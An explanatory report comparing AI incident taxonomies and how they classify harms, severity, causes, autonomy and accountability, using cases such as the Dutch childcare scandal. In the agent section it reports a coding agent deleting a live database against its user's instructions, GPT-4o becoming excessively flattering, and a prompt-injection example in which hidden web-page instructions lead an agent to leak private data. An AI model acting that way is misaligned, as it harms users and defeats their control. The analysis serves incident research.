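The Dutch childcare benefits scandal looks quite different under each taxonomy. Hoffmann and Frase assign it two harms, financial loss and differential treatment. The automated classification in the AI Incident Database gives it one MIT subdomain, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. The table below goes further by applying the published definitions to several parts of the case, including a finding, reported by DutchNews.nl, that the tax office's approach broke privacy law.

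| Part of the case | CSET framework | AIAAIC taxonomy | MIT domain taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents lost benefits and fell into debt | Financial loss | Financial loss; loss of benefits | No specific category |
| The model disadvantaged immigrant families | Differential treatment | Discrimination | Unfair discrimination (1.1) |
| Officials treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes | Violation of rights | Loss of due process; loss of dignity | No close match |
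| The tax office broke privacy law | Infringement of privacy | Privacy loss, if unlawful use counts as "exposure" | Compromise of privacy (2.1), if the model inferred private facts |
| The model was a self-learning "black box" | Not a harm | Not a harm | Lack of transparency (7.4) |

AIAAIC's categories keep the most detail about what happened to the parents. A welfare rights group could search "loss of benefits" for similar cases, whereas CSET's "financial loss" would also return voice-cloning scams and stock market crashes. The extra detail makes annotation harder, because an annotator has to consider 69 definitions and decide whether, for example, "loss of dignity" applies to a family that officials wrongly accused.

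The MIT taxonomy is the only one of the three with a category for the model's opacity. Recording that opacity could help prevent another such case, since officials who can't see why a model flagged a claim will struggle to notice its mistakes. But the published classification leaves it out. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to span several domains, while the MIT tracker's classifier assigns each incident one domain and one subdomain. Because this incident's only label is "unfair discrimination", someone searching by subdomain can't tell that anyone lost money.

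None of the taxonomies has a specific category for another harm in the scandal, the removal of children from their homes. CSET's broad category for human rights violations could include it. An AIAAIC annotator could enter "trauma" if the sources reported it, but that describes an effect of the removal. It is also uncertain how many of these removals the model contributed to, so many annotators would probably leave them out.

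### How severe was the harm?

A bruise and a death are both physical harm, so a list of harm types doesn't distinguish between them. CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, addressed this by giving each incident a single severity rating. The AI Incident Database shows 46 incidents rated negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, six severe and 16 unclear. An incident was rated "moderate" if it injured or nearly injured people, or if it materially affected their finances or civil liberties, so annotators had to decide how great a loss of liberty was as serious as an injury.

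Hoffmann and Frase left severity out of the 2023 framework but planned to add it later, along with the number of people a harm reaches. They said research on how to measure both was continuing, particularly for intangible harm.

Mylius based the severity scale for what became the MIT AI Incident Tracker on CSET's categories. In his 2025 version, a language model summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. It then rated each harm's severity in a separate step, using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The scale then had ten categories. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, it now has 13, with the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels.

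The research group MIT FutureTech published criteria for the ten original categories when it asked experts to forecast harm from AI. Four of the ten appear below in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
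| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
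| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

The numerical criteria are easy to apply if the reports contain the numbers, though no level covers a loss of between $10 billion and $100 billion. The levels are so wide that the death of Elaine Herzberg in the Uber crash would be at the same level as an accident that killed 99 people. The scale has to include the end of civilisation, so it can't make fine distinctions among the events that databases contain.

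In other categories, the criteria depend on a few adjectives. For differential treatment, "clear to systemic discrimination" is minor and "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" is substantial. A rater would have to decide whether the Dutch tax office's discrimination was systemic or institutionalised, and many people would use either word. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two expert reviewers reached only "fair" agreement on severity.

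The financial thresholds also don't account for how much money the victims had. A mistaken demand for €542 is rated negligible even if the woman who receives it lives on benefits. However, spread, or the number of people affected, can greatly affect the rating. If 20,000 Dutch parents each had to repay €3,000, each family's loss would be negligible on its own, but the total of €60 million would make the incident substantial, the same rating as for one bank that lost €60 million. Hoffmann and Frase's plan to record severity and spread separately would distinguish these cases.

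Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad in every category. This is sensible, since that claim would make a company's loss of $2 million as bad as somebody's death. But MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm. To pick the highest, they had to treat levels in different categories as comparable. Anyone who counts "severe incidents" across categories makes the same assumption.

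Counts of the lowest severity level can also mislead, because the tracker rates every incident in every category and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A chart showing hundreds of incidents with negligible environmental damage may therefore include hundreds of scams and car crashes that did not damage the environment at all.

Researchers also have to decide how many of an incident's later consequences to count. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a dataset with three severity ratings for each of ten harms. These separately cover harm directly associated with the incident, secondary harm, and harm that the rater inferred from the available information. In the Dutch case, the loss of benefits would be direct, and a family's later eviction would presumably be secondary. With only one rating, a rater would have to either ignore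 the eviction or treat it like the loss of benefits.

### Who was harmed?

CSET's taxonomy for the AIID has different rules about the victims of tangible and intangible harm. Tangible harm must affect a specific entity that could in principle be identified, such as the victim of a deepfake scam or the patients whom a hospital's faulty software misdiagnosed. The annotator doesn't need their names. For intangible harm, the entity only has to be "characterizable", meaning that the annotator can describe a group by a shared characteristic. This could be part of people's identity, such as race or religion, or an experience, such as a medical diagnosis or being present at the incident.

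Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the lower threshold with Google's AdSense, which places ads on web pages. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up ads for criminal record checks significantly more often than searches for names associated with white people. Nobody could list everyone affected, because they would include people whose names a landlord or employer had searched for, most of whom would never find out. But the group is easy to characterise by race, as suggested by people's names, so CSET can record an intangible harm.

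If CSET required identifiable victims here too, its data would exclude this case. But if an employer saw one of these advertisements and rejected an applicant because of it, the advertisement would also have caused a tangible harm, since an identifiable person would have lost income. Such a case would be very hard to find because only the employer would know the reason for the rejection.

CSET's totals for tangible and intangible harm are risky to compare because the two types have different thresholds. A higher total for intangible harm could mean that such harm is more common, or just that the threshold for counting it is lower.

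Annotators can also disagree about who belongs to the harmed group. On a narrow reading, the AdSense advertisements harmed the people whose names triggered them. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) classifies the case as "demeaning social groups" because the advertisements reinforced a false association between Black people and crime. On this reading, they harmed Black people generally, including those whose names never triggered one. CSET's category, differential treatment, focuses on unequal results for particular searches, while Shelby and colleagues are concerned with what the results imply about a whole group.

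The CSET taxonomy counts differential treatment only if it is based on a listed protected characteristic. According to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database, these characteristics include race, sex, disability, immigrant status, ideology and financial means, so an algorithm that singles out poor people can qualify. Children are not a protected class in the US federal law that CSET consulted, so the taxonomy has a separate field for incidents involving minors. Annotators may record discrimination only if there is clear evidence that it occurred, and can't infer it from discrimination by similar systems.

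AIAAIC also records the types of stakeholder an incident affected. *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses these records to study harm by stakeholder as well as by category. It uses them rather than the OECD's, whose automated classification often captures stakeholders inconsistently. This breakdown can show, for example, whether a type of harm falls mainly on a system's users or on people who never chose to use it.

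### Harms that build up across many events

All these methods start with an incident, but some harms don't come from any single incident. If a thousand companies each hire slightly fewer junior staff because software does part of the work, many people may be unable to find jobs, although no single decision would look like an AI harm. An annotator applying CSET's conditions could not identify a victim, because nobody knows who would have been hired, and could not link any one person's unemployment to a particular system.

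Shelby and colleagues discuss such harms in a review of 172 publications on algorithmic systems, mostly from computing research. They divide harms into five types:

- **Representational harms** reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, as in the AdSense case.
- **Allocative harms** deprive people of resources or opportunities, such as jobs, housing and benefits.
- **Quality-of-service harms** occur when a system works less well for some groups.
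- **Interpersonal harms** damage relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control. They include stalking, harassment and loss of privacy.
- **Social system harms** affect society as a whole, through misinformation, growing inequality, lost jobs or damage to the environment.

They observe that social system harms are often indirect and "do not necessarily arise from a single incident". Quality-of-service harms can build up in a similar way. In one study they cite, speech recognition systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The AIID's editors exclude ordinary inconveniences, so a single misheard word would not justify an incident record. But over years of use, some people spend far more time than others repeating themselves or changing how they speak.

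Several taxonomies have categories for harms that accumulate. AIAAIC's includes job losses, societal inequality and carbon emissions, and one domain in MIT's covers socioeconomic and environmental harm. Over 75 percent of the documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed discuss this domain, but it accounts for only 24 (1.6 percent) of the 1,498 incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. An earlier version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

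The harms that get recorded tend to involve an identifiable event. In a round-up of incidents 1471 to 1618, the AI Incident Database (2026) put only five in its group for economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. These included AI-assisted layoffs, the scoring of job applicants and claims about rent-setting software. A vacancy that a company never advertises lacks the date, employer and affected workers that make a layoff identifiable.

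Defenders of incident databases can reply that a record of discrete events need not capture everything. A register of road accidents helps make roads safer even though it doesn't measure exhaust fumes. Employment surveys and electricity statistics are better suited to measuring lost jobs and energy use. The MIT tracker's team acknowledges that its scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture diffuse harms such as labour displacement.

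Keeping trends out also helps prevent counting errors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a language model grouped records from three databases into incidents, with instructions to keep reports of trends separate from reports of single events. If an article about a wave of deepfake scams counted as an incident alongside the individual scams, the data would include the same victims twice. If the model merged them all into one record, most of the individual scams would disappear from the count.

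This reply works as long as people use incident data only for what it can show. An engineer studying why delivery robots hit pedestrians doesn't need the database to cover unemployment. But a government that set priorities by counting incidents in each domain would conclude that socioeconomic harm from AI hardly matters, when the low count mainly reflects how the databases collect cases. This mistake is a real possibility, because Hoffmann and Frase hope that incident data will help policymakers set priorities for regulation.

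### Harms that people would describe differently

A database can also record the right event but miss part of the harm. Shelby and colleagues quote a user of voice technology who objected that, to be understood, "I have to change how I speak and who I am". An engineer might record this as a high word error rate, and an annotator using the MIT taxonomy would probably choose "unequal performance across groups". Both are accurate, but neither conveys that she felt she had to be somebody else to use the technology. CSET's annotators could record differential treatment if there was clear evidence that the system worked worse for a protected group, but their taxonomy has no field for the alienation she described.

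Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories have this weakness. They drew the categories from academic publications, which mostly reflect Eurocentric views and may describe harms differently from the communities that experience them, and they left out community advocacy work. They also warn that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms it doesn't list.

Abercrombie and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with what they call a human-centred design. They started from documented effects on people rather than technical faults, recruited volunteers of different nationalities and professions, and sought comments from outside experts and the public. Their taxonomy includes harms a safety engineer might not think of, such as cultural dispossession, which covers the erasure or inappropriate reuse of a community's ways of speaking, humour or voices.

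However, the volunteers joined through an open call, so they were people with the time and interest to classify AI harms. Involving them is different from asking Dutch parents or French benefit claimants what had happened to them. Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when Abercrombie and colleagues published it. They also warn that putting an event in a general category can make it seem less important, because the harm to one group may be much worse than the category suggests.

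This objection applies even if incident databases need not cover everything, because here the event is already in the database. More categories would help in some cases, but each one gives annotators another boundary to disagree about. A simpler remedy is to keep the affected people's own words next to the standard labels. Researchers could still count the labels, and anyone who doubted them could read what the people had said. But this depends on a journalist having interviewed them. The AI Incident Database's record of the French case has only one report, and many other incidents have no published account by the people who were harmed.

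## Who or what causes the harm

Two people can suffer the same type of harm from AI for very different reasons. One loses money because a welfare office's software miscalculates her benefits, another because a fraudster clones his daughter's voice. Better testing of the software might have protected her, but it would have done nothing for him. Incident databases therefore record causes as well as harms. The trouble is that "cause" can refer to any of three things:

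- which actor contributed to the harm (the system's developer, its deployer, a user or an attacker);
- whether that actor intended harm;
- what went wrong in the technology, or in the organisation that used it.

Who caused a harm, whether they intended it, and whether the software malfunctioned can vary independently. A developer can cause harm on purpose or by mistake, and a user can cause it deliberately with software that works correctly. If a database has only one field for the cause, two annotators who agree on every fact may still fill it in differently.

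### Developers, deployers, users and attackers

One organisation can have several roles. Hoffmann gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys, while the people who chat with it are its users. If OpenAI built a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, OpenAI would still be the developer, but the insurer would be the deployer and its customers the users.

Attackers fit this scheme badly. In one case, hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, and the AIID lists them as deployers alongside the company. *Whose Risks Count?* does not use the database's labels for this reason. Its coders identify the actors from the incident record and news reports, using the EU AI Act's definitions. Under those definitions, someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer. Anyone who counts incidents by the AIID's deployer labels may mix companies that run AI systems with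 criminals who abuse them.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5 percent of them, and in almost 45 percent of all incidents they were the same organisation. Neither was known in 9.4 percent. About 80 percent of those cases involved deepfakes, which people often share anonymously.

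### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann found recurring patterns in how AI led to harm in the incidents that CSET annotated, and in October 2025 sorted these patterns into six mechanisms, three for intentional harm and three for unintentional harm.

In *harm by design*, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose. Hoffmann's examples include "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs, mostly of women and girls, into fake nudes. In *misuse*, the user intends harm but the developer does not. In 2023, for example, members of the online forum 4chan used a voice synthesis model from ElevenLabs to produce hateful and violent speech in celebrities' voices.

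In *attacks on AI systems*, someone exploits a security weakness. Investigators got ChatGPT to release some of its training data, including people's phone numbers and addresses. Most attacks in the AIID are experiments that led to no real-world harm. People often attack a generative model to get around its safeguards and then misuse it, so one incident can involve both mechanisms.

*AI failures* include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the hours wrong for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Many people lost much of their care even though their needs had not changed.

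*Failures of human oversight* occur when people who are supposed to catch a system's mistakes don't. The testing organisation ETS ran an English test for immigrants to the UK and used voice recognition to check whether one person had sat the test for several others. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. Two staff reviewers had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet reviewers agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the software too readily and anchored their judgements to its output.

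*Integration harm* is the least obvious of the six. The system works as intended and nobody attacks or misuses it, but it causes harm in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann's example is ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, which Chicago's police introduced in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day over the following six years, double the earlier level. Officers checking these alerts could not answer emergency calls. Dispatch to 911 calls slowed, and officers arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest.

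Even a correct alert takes an officer away from other work, so better gunfire detection would only partly solve this problem. The department would also need more officers or different rules for prioritizing calls. The people affected were callers who may never have heard of ShotSpotter. To any one of them, a late patrol car would have looked like ordinary understaffing, and CSET's direct-link test would be very hard to apply to one call. Evaluators found the pattern only by comparing response times across the city. Hoffmann thinks the AIID may underrepresent integration harm because journalists prefer more spectacular events.

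The mechanism can differ between incidents, even when they involve the same product. Richards and colleagues mention another Chicago case, in which an innocent man spent nearly a year in custody on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter recordings, before prosecutors dropped it for lack of evidence. Busy patrol cars did not cause this harm. To classify it, an annotator would have to know whether the system had misinterpreted the sounds or investigators had read too much into them.

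Integration harm is hard to classify under broader schemes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A case like ShotSpotter would fit none of these well, since nobody misused the system, it could do damage without malfunctioning, and the harm came from its use by one city's police.

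### The check on 200 incidents

Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on 200 randomly chosen incidents, because CSET's annotated cases were not a random sample and the AIID had grown by more than half since 2023. Several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so Hoffmann assigned each incident to one or more of them, and the counts add up to more than 200.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, far more than any other mechanism. Hoffmann could tell that 48 incidents were either harm by design or misuse, but not which. Most incidents came from the unintentional mechanisms.

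Because the sample was random, it supports estimates for the whole database. If Hoffmann's labels are right, AI failures contributed to roughly 38 to 51 percent of AIID incidents at the time, allowing for sampling error. The share may be much higher or lower for AI harm generally.

The finding that most incidents were unintentional also depends on a rule for borderline cases. Hoffmann describes intention as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard for foreseeable harm. Outsiders rarely know what a company's managers considered before a launch, so Hoffmann classified borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. A stricter annotator would classify some of them as intentional.

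### Why "nudify" apps are hard to classify

The 48 undecided incidents make up almost a quarter of the sample. In each, somebody meant to do harm, but it is unclear whether the developer did too.

Lawmakers need to know whether a harm comes from systems built to cause it or from the abuse of general ones, because the remedies differ. If developers are building systems specifically to undress people in photographs, a ban on making and offering such systems addresses the problem. Asking these developers to add safeguards would be pointless, since the harmful output is what they are selling. If people are abusing general image generators instead, a ban on "nudify" apps would not cover those generators. Their developers could filter outputs or restrict access, but Hoffmann points out that a model cannot detect malicious intent, so a safeguard that stops it from writing phishing emails will probably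 also stop it from writing some legitimate ones.

Public reports often lack the detail needed to identify who or what caused the harm. In one AIID incident, someone used an AI app to make fake nude images of girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. The word "app" suggests a purpose-built tool but doesn't identify the model it ran on. Reports on a similar case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, contain even less detail. According to Richards and colleagues, some students and staff said they had seen the images in private group chats, but police had not recovered any. Without the images, investigators struggled to identify who had made them, let alone what software was used.

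Sometimes a harm is both "by design" and the result of misuse. Suppose a small company builds a "nudify" app around a general image model, against the wishes of the model's developer. The app is harmful by design, but the company is misusing the model. An annotator has to decide whether "the AI system" is the app or the model, and a regulator may want to act on both. It would help to record the intentions of the app's developer and the model's developer separately, and to allow "unknown" for each.

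### Technical causes and degrees of certainty

Hoffmann's "AI failure" covers incidents ranging from a biased hiring tool to a car that fails to detect a fire engine. An engineer trying to avoid repeating a failure needs more detail, which the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is meant to provide. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe its three linked sets of labels, which record what the system was meant to do, what technology it used and why it failed.

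The annotator works from the easiest question to the hardest. For an incident involving automatic translation, the news reports will state the system's goal. The annotator then looks up which technologies were involved in earlier translation incidents and uses this, along with expert knowledge, to judge which technology the system probably used. From the goal and technology, the annotator infers probable failures. The annotator attaches a passage from the reports to each label, can add their reasoning, and marks the label as "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does.

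In the first 41 incidents, about 49 percent of the labels were "known" and 51 percent "potential". Each incident had an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows that annotators rarely had to guess at a system's goal but were less certain about its technology. The most common "potential" goals appear in one incident each, whereas convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used to analyse images, are marked "known" in 47 incidents and "potential" in 39. The most common known failure, recorded in 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which roughly means that a system performed badly in situations unlike those it had learned from.

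GMF's two confidence labels are its most useful feature, because a researcher can exclude the guesses and check whether a result still holds. However, annotators infer causes partly from the labels on similar incidents, so an early mistake can be repeated in later cases and begin to look like a pattern. Technical categories also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that a technology-based taxonomy from before transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". GMF allows new labels, but older incidents won't have them unless someone adds them.

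GMF also barely covers the role of organisations. It could help explain why ETS's software flagged nearly every recording, but it has no label for the reviewers' willingness to accept those flags. Pittaras and McGregor recognise that incidents usually have several kinds of cause and planned to add perspectives from fields such as ethics and governance.

### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT causal taxonomy is much simpler. It has three fields: the entity that caused the harm (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives these totals from the automated labels on 988 incidents:

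| Field | Most common value | Second | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 699 | Human: 281 | 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional: 560 | Intentional: 416 | 12 |
| Timing | After deployment: 958 | Before deployment: 22 | 8 |

About 57 percent of incidents are unintentional, which agrees with Hoffmann's finding that most are. But both analyses use the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence that the same is true of AI harm outside it.

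The entity and intent fields are easy to misread when combined, because an incident labelled "AI" and "intentional" can reflect the intention of a person whom the entity field doesn't mention. Under the taxonomy, an outcome is intentional if it was expected from the pursuit of a goal, and the taxonomy's own example is an AI that somebody programmed to deceive. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have both labels, since only 289 incidents have the entity "human" or "other". A reader might wrongly conclude that an AI system meant to do harm in all of these cases.

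The entity field has a similar problem with accidents. Its definition of "human" includes choosing poor training data, and its definition of "AI" includes a system's own decisions. If a developer trains a hiring tool on bad data and the tool rejects qualified women, both categories apply, and the annotator must decide which was the main cause.

Classifying incidents by timing distinguishes few of them, because 97 percent have the same value, as expected in a database of events that mostly happened to real users. The categories in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* are probably more useful, because they distinguish failures in a system's design and development, its release, its deployment and the later use of its outputs. The Arkansas algorithm harmed people after deployment, but the errors were in the software, and correcting them before launch would have prevented the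 harm.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, combines the three MIT fields into eight fixed types, such as "human, intentional, after deployment", and gives each incident exactly one. This makes incidents easy to count, but the types leave out "other", so an incident that the reports leave unclear must be given a type that may not fit.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

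AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, email accounts and code editors, which gives them more ways to cause harm than a system that only produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden instructions and send its user's private data to a stranger. In that case, poor input filtering is a system factor, the malicious page is a contextual factor, and mistaking the page's text for a legitimate instruction is a cognitive error. Recording every factor, rather than just one, is useful because the developer can improve the filter and whoever runs the agent can block untrustworthy sites.

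The Agent Incident Registry of September 2026 puts some of this into practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes 487 records and requires each to have fields for the agent's role in the event, its autonomy, the tools it had, how the event started, what happened to any safeguards, and the supporting evidence. Other databases cover some of these points, but usually in prose or in optional fields. The registry gives every event one of four causal roles:

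| Role | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 | 0 |

A lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations would belong in the third row if the registry covered the case, since the lawyer took the consequential step. The boundaries between roles are often unclear, and the curators marked the role as debatable in 113 records, or 23 percent. They calculated that reassigning these records could put the share of agent-acted events with actual harm between 27 and 42 percent, compared with 33 percent under their own labels.

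The registry also separates events with an attacker from those without one. Of the 184 records with actual harm, 92 involved attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use, and 87 were safety failures that no adversary had triggered. In one of the best-known failures, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The curators compared their records with InjecAgent, a security test for agents. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database without being attacked. Causal categories can reveal this kind of gap without any claim about how common each cause is.

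Curators can't always fill in a required field. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources didn't report how safeguards performed, and the curators could not establish the level of tool access for any record. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators need an agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools to find the cause of a failure, and that public databases seldom have any of these. Developers can be uncertain about causes too. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination.

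The registry discloses that its authors' employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it. It includes the coding rules and the evidence for each record, so others can check their work.

### Levels of autonomy

Both CSET and the registry record how independently a system was operating. CSET uses three levels, described on the charts page of the AI Incident Database, and the registry uses four. The table shows which levels roughly correspond.

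| Situation | CSET | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds to a request and doesn't own an ongoing task | Level 3, if a person decides what to do with the output | Assistant |
| The system needs a person's approval for consequential steps | Level 3, human in the loop | Approval-gated copilot |
| The system acts while a person watches and can override it | Level 2, human on the loop | No exact equivalent |
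| The system takes several steps within a task that a person has delegated | Level 1 or 2, depending on supervision | Semi-autonomous |
| The system acts continuously, and nobody approves or supervises its actions | Level 1, fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The registry classifies the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval but was working on a task its user had given it. Under CSET's scheme, the classification would depend on whether the user was watching at the time, so one set of labels can't simply be converted into the other.

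The registry's raw harm rates at these levels are not evidence that more autonomous systems are more dangerous. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, actual harm occurred in 8 percent of those involving assistants and 54 percent of those involving fully autonomous systems. But many of the assistant records are weaknesses that security researchers reported before anyone was harmed. After adjustment for how events became public, the rates across the full set of records were 42 percent for assistants and 45 percent for fully autonomous systems. Some of the groups used in the adjustment are very small, so the result can't prove that autonomy makes no difference.

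The levels also describe formal control, which can differ a lot from real control. ETS's reviewers were "in the loop" and had the final say on every test, but they used that power badly. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car are "on the loop", but US road safety investigators found many crashes in which the car handed back control less than one second before impact, too late for almost any driver to use it.

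### Who answers for the harm

Richards and colleagues studied what happens after an incident, particularly whether the organisations involved respond. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 were the official, proactive responses the editors had wanted. In others, companies answered journalists' questions, often by blaming someone else. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

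Many of the remaining tags were on reports about victims, campaigners and legislators. In the Westfield case, parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old student met lawmakers in Washington, and New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, although nobody had publicly identified the software or the person responsible.

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which neither was known made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with tagged responses. This comparison is weaker than it looks because an unknown developer cannot issue an official response. The tags in the second group must therefore reflect other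 people's reactions, such as public outrage, which do not show that anyone was held to account. Only 48 incidents had tagged responses, so a few cases could also change the percentages considerably.

The five official responses are better evidence, since in most incidents the developer and deployer were known and could have responded. But a company may have responded somewhere the AIID's contributors didn't look. Richards and colleagues offer tentative evidence that a company's response depends on who was harmed. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post promising to improve. When a later Microsoft incident harmed an organisation, the company opened an investigation within a month.

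A causal label can't fill this gap because it doesn't establish blame. Richards and colleagues note that blame depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and avoidable, what duties each party had and what others contributed. In Arkansas, "AI failure" is an accurate label for the algorithm's errors, but a reader who saw only that label might think nobody was at fault. People had complained about the algorithm's decisions, yet neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

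"Failure of human oversight" can mislead in the opposite direction, by drawing attention to the last person who could have stepped in. The US investigators attributed drivers' inattention in partly automated cars at least partly to manufacturers' design choices. Hoffmann also describes doctors who follow an opioid risk score against their patients' interests because they fear prosecution or losing their licence if they appear to overprescribe. The doctors make the final decision, but the pressure on them comes from the law and from how the authorities use the data.

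Blame can also shift while the mechanism stays the same. People have typically blamed the human operator when an automated vehicle crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, Richards and colleagues found journalists asking why the company was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished. An annotator could give this crash the same causal labels as one blamed on the operator.

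## Whether different classifiers choose the same category

Suppose a database records 40 cases of discrimination in one year and 60 in the next. The increase could be real, or a new annotator might have interpreted discrimination more broadly. To tell which, we need to know how consistently people apply the category. The first of the five premises behind shared categories is that people apply them consistently. Researchers test this by having two or more people classify the same incidents independently and measuring how often they agree. They can test a language model in the same way.

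### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of ratings on which two raters chose the same value. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when one value is very common. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each rate 100 harms as "negligible" or "minor":

| | Ben: negligible | Ben: minor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana: negligible | 90 | 4 |
| Ana: minor | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 harms, so exact match is 92 percent. But each of them calls 94 harms negligible, so they would agree most of the time even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "negligible" 88.4 percent of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and "minor" 0.4 percent of the time (0.06 × 0.06), which makes 88.7 percent before rounding. Cohen's kappa corrects for this expected agreement:

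κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

*Harm is not Universal* (2026), a study of harmful AI-generated images, warns that kappa can mislead for rare categories, because raters with high raw agreement can still get a low score. Whether 0.29 is misleading here depends on what the ratings are for. If someone wants to know whether most harms are negligible, Ana and Ben give the same answer. But if an investigator wants a list of the more serious cases, Ana and Ben each list six, and only two cases appear on both lists.

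Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On an ordered scale, though, a rater who says "minor" is closer to one who says "substantial" than to one who says "catastrophic". Quadratic weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here *i* and *j* are the levels the two raters chose, and *k* is the number of levels. O_ij is the share of ratings with that combination, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. On a five-level scale, a disagreement of four levels counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. With only two levels, the formula gives the same result as ordinary kappa, so Ana and Ben still score 0.29.

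### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's June 2026 pilot measured agreement with exact match and weighted kappa. It used ten incidents from the AIID, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the language model and used no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for every rating.

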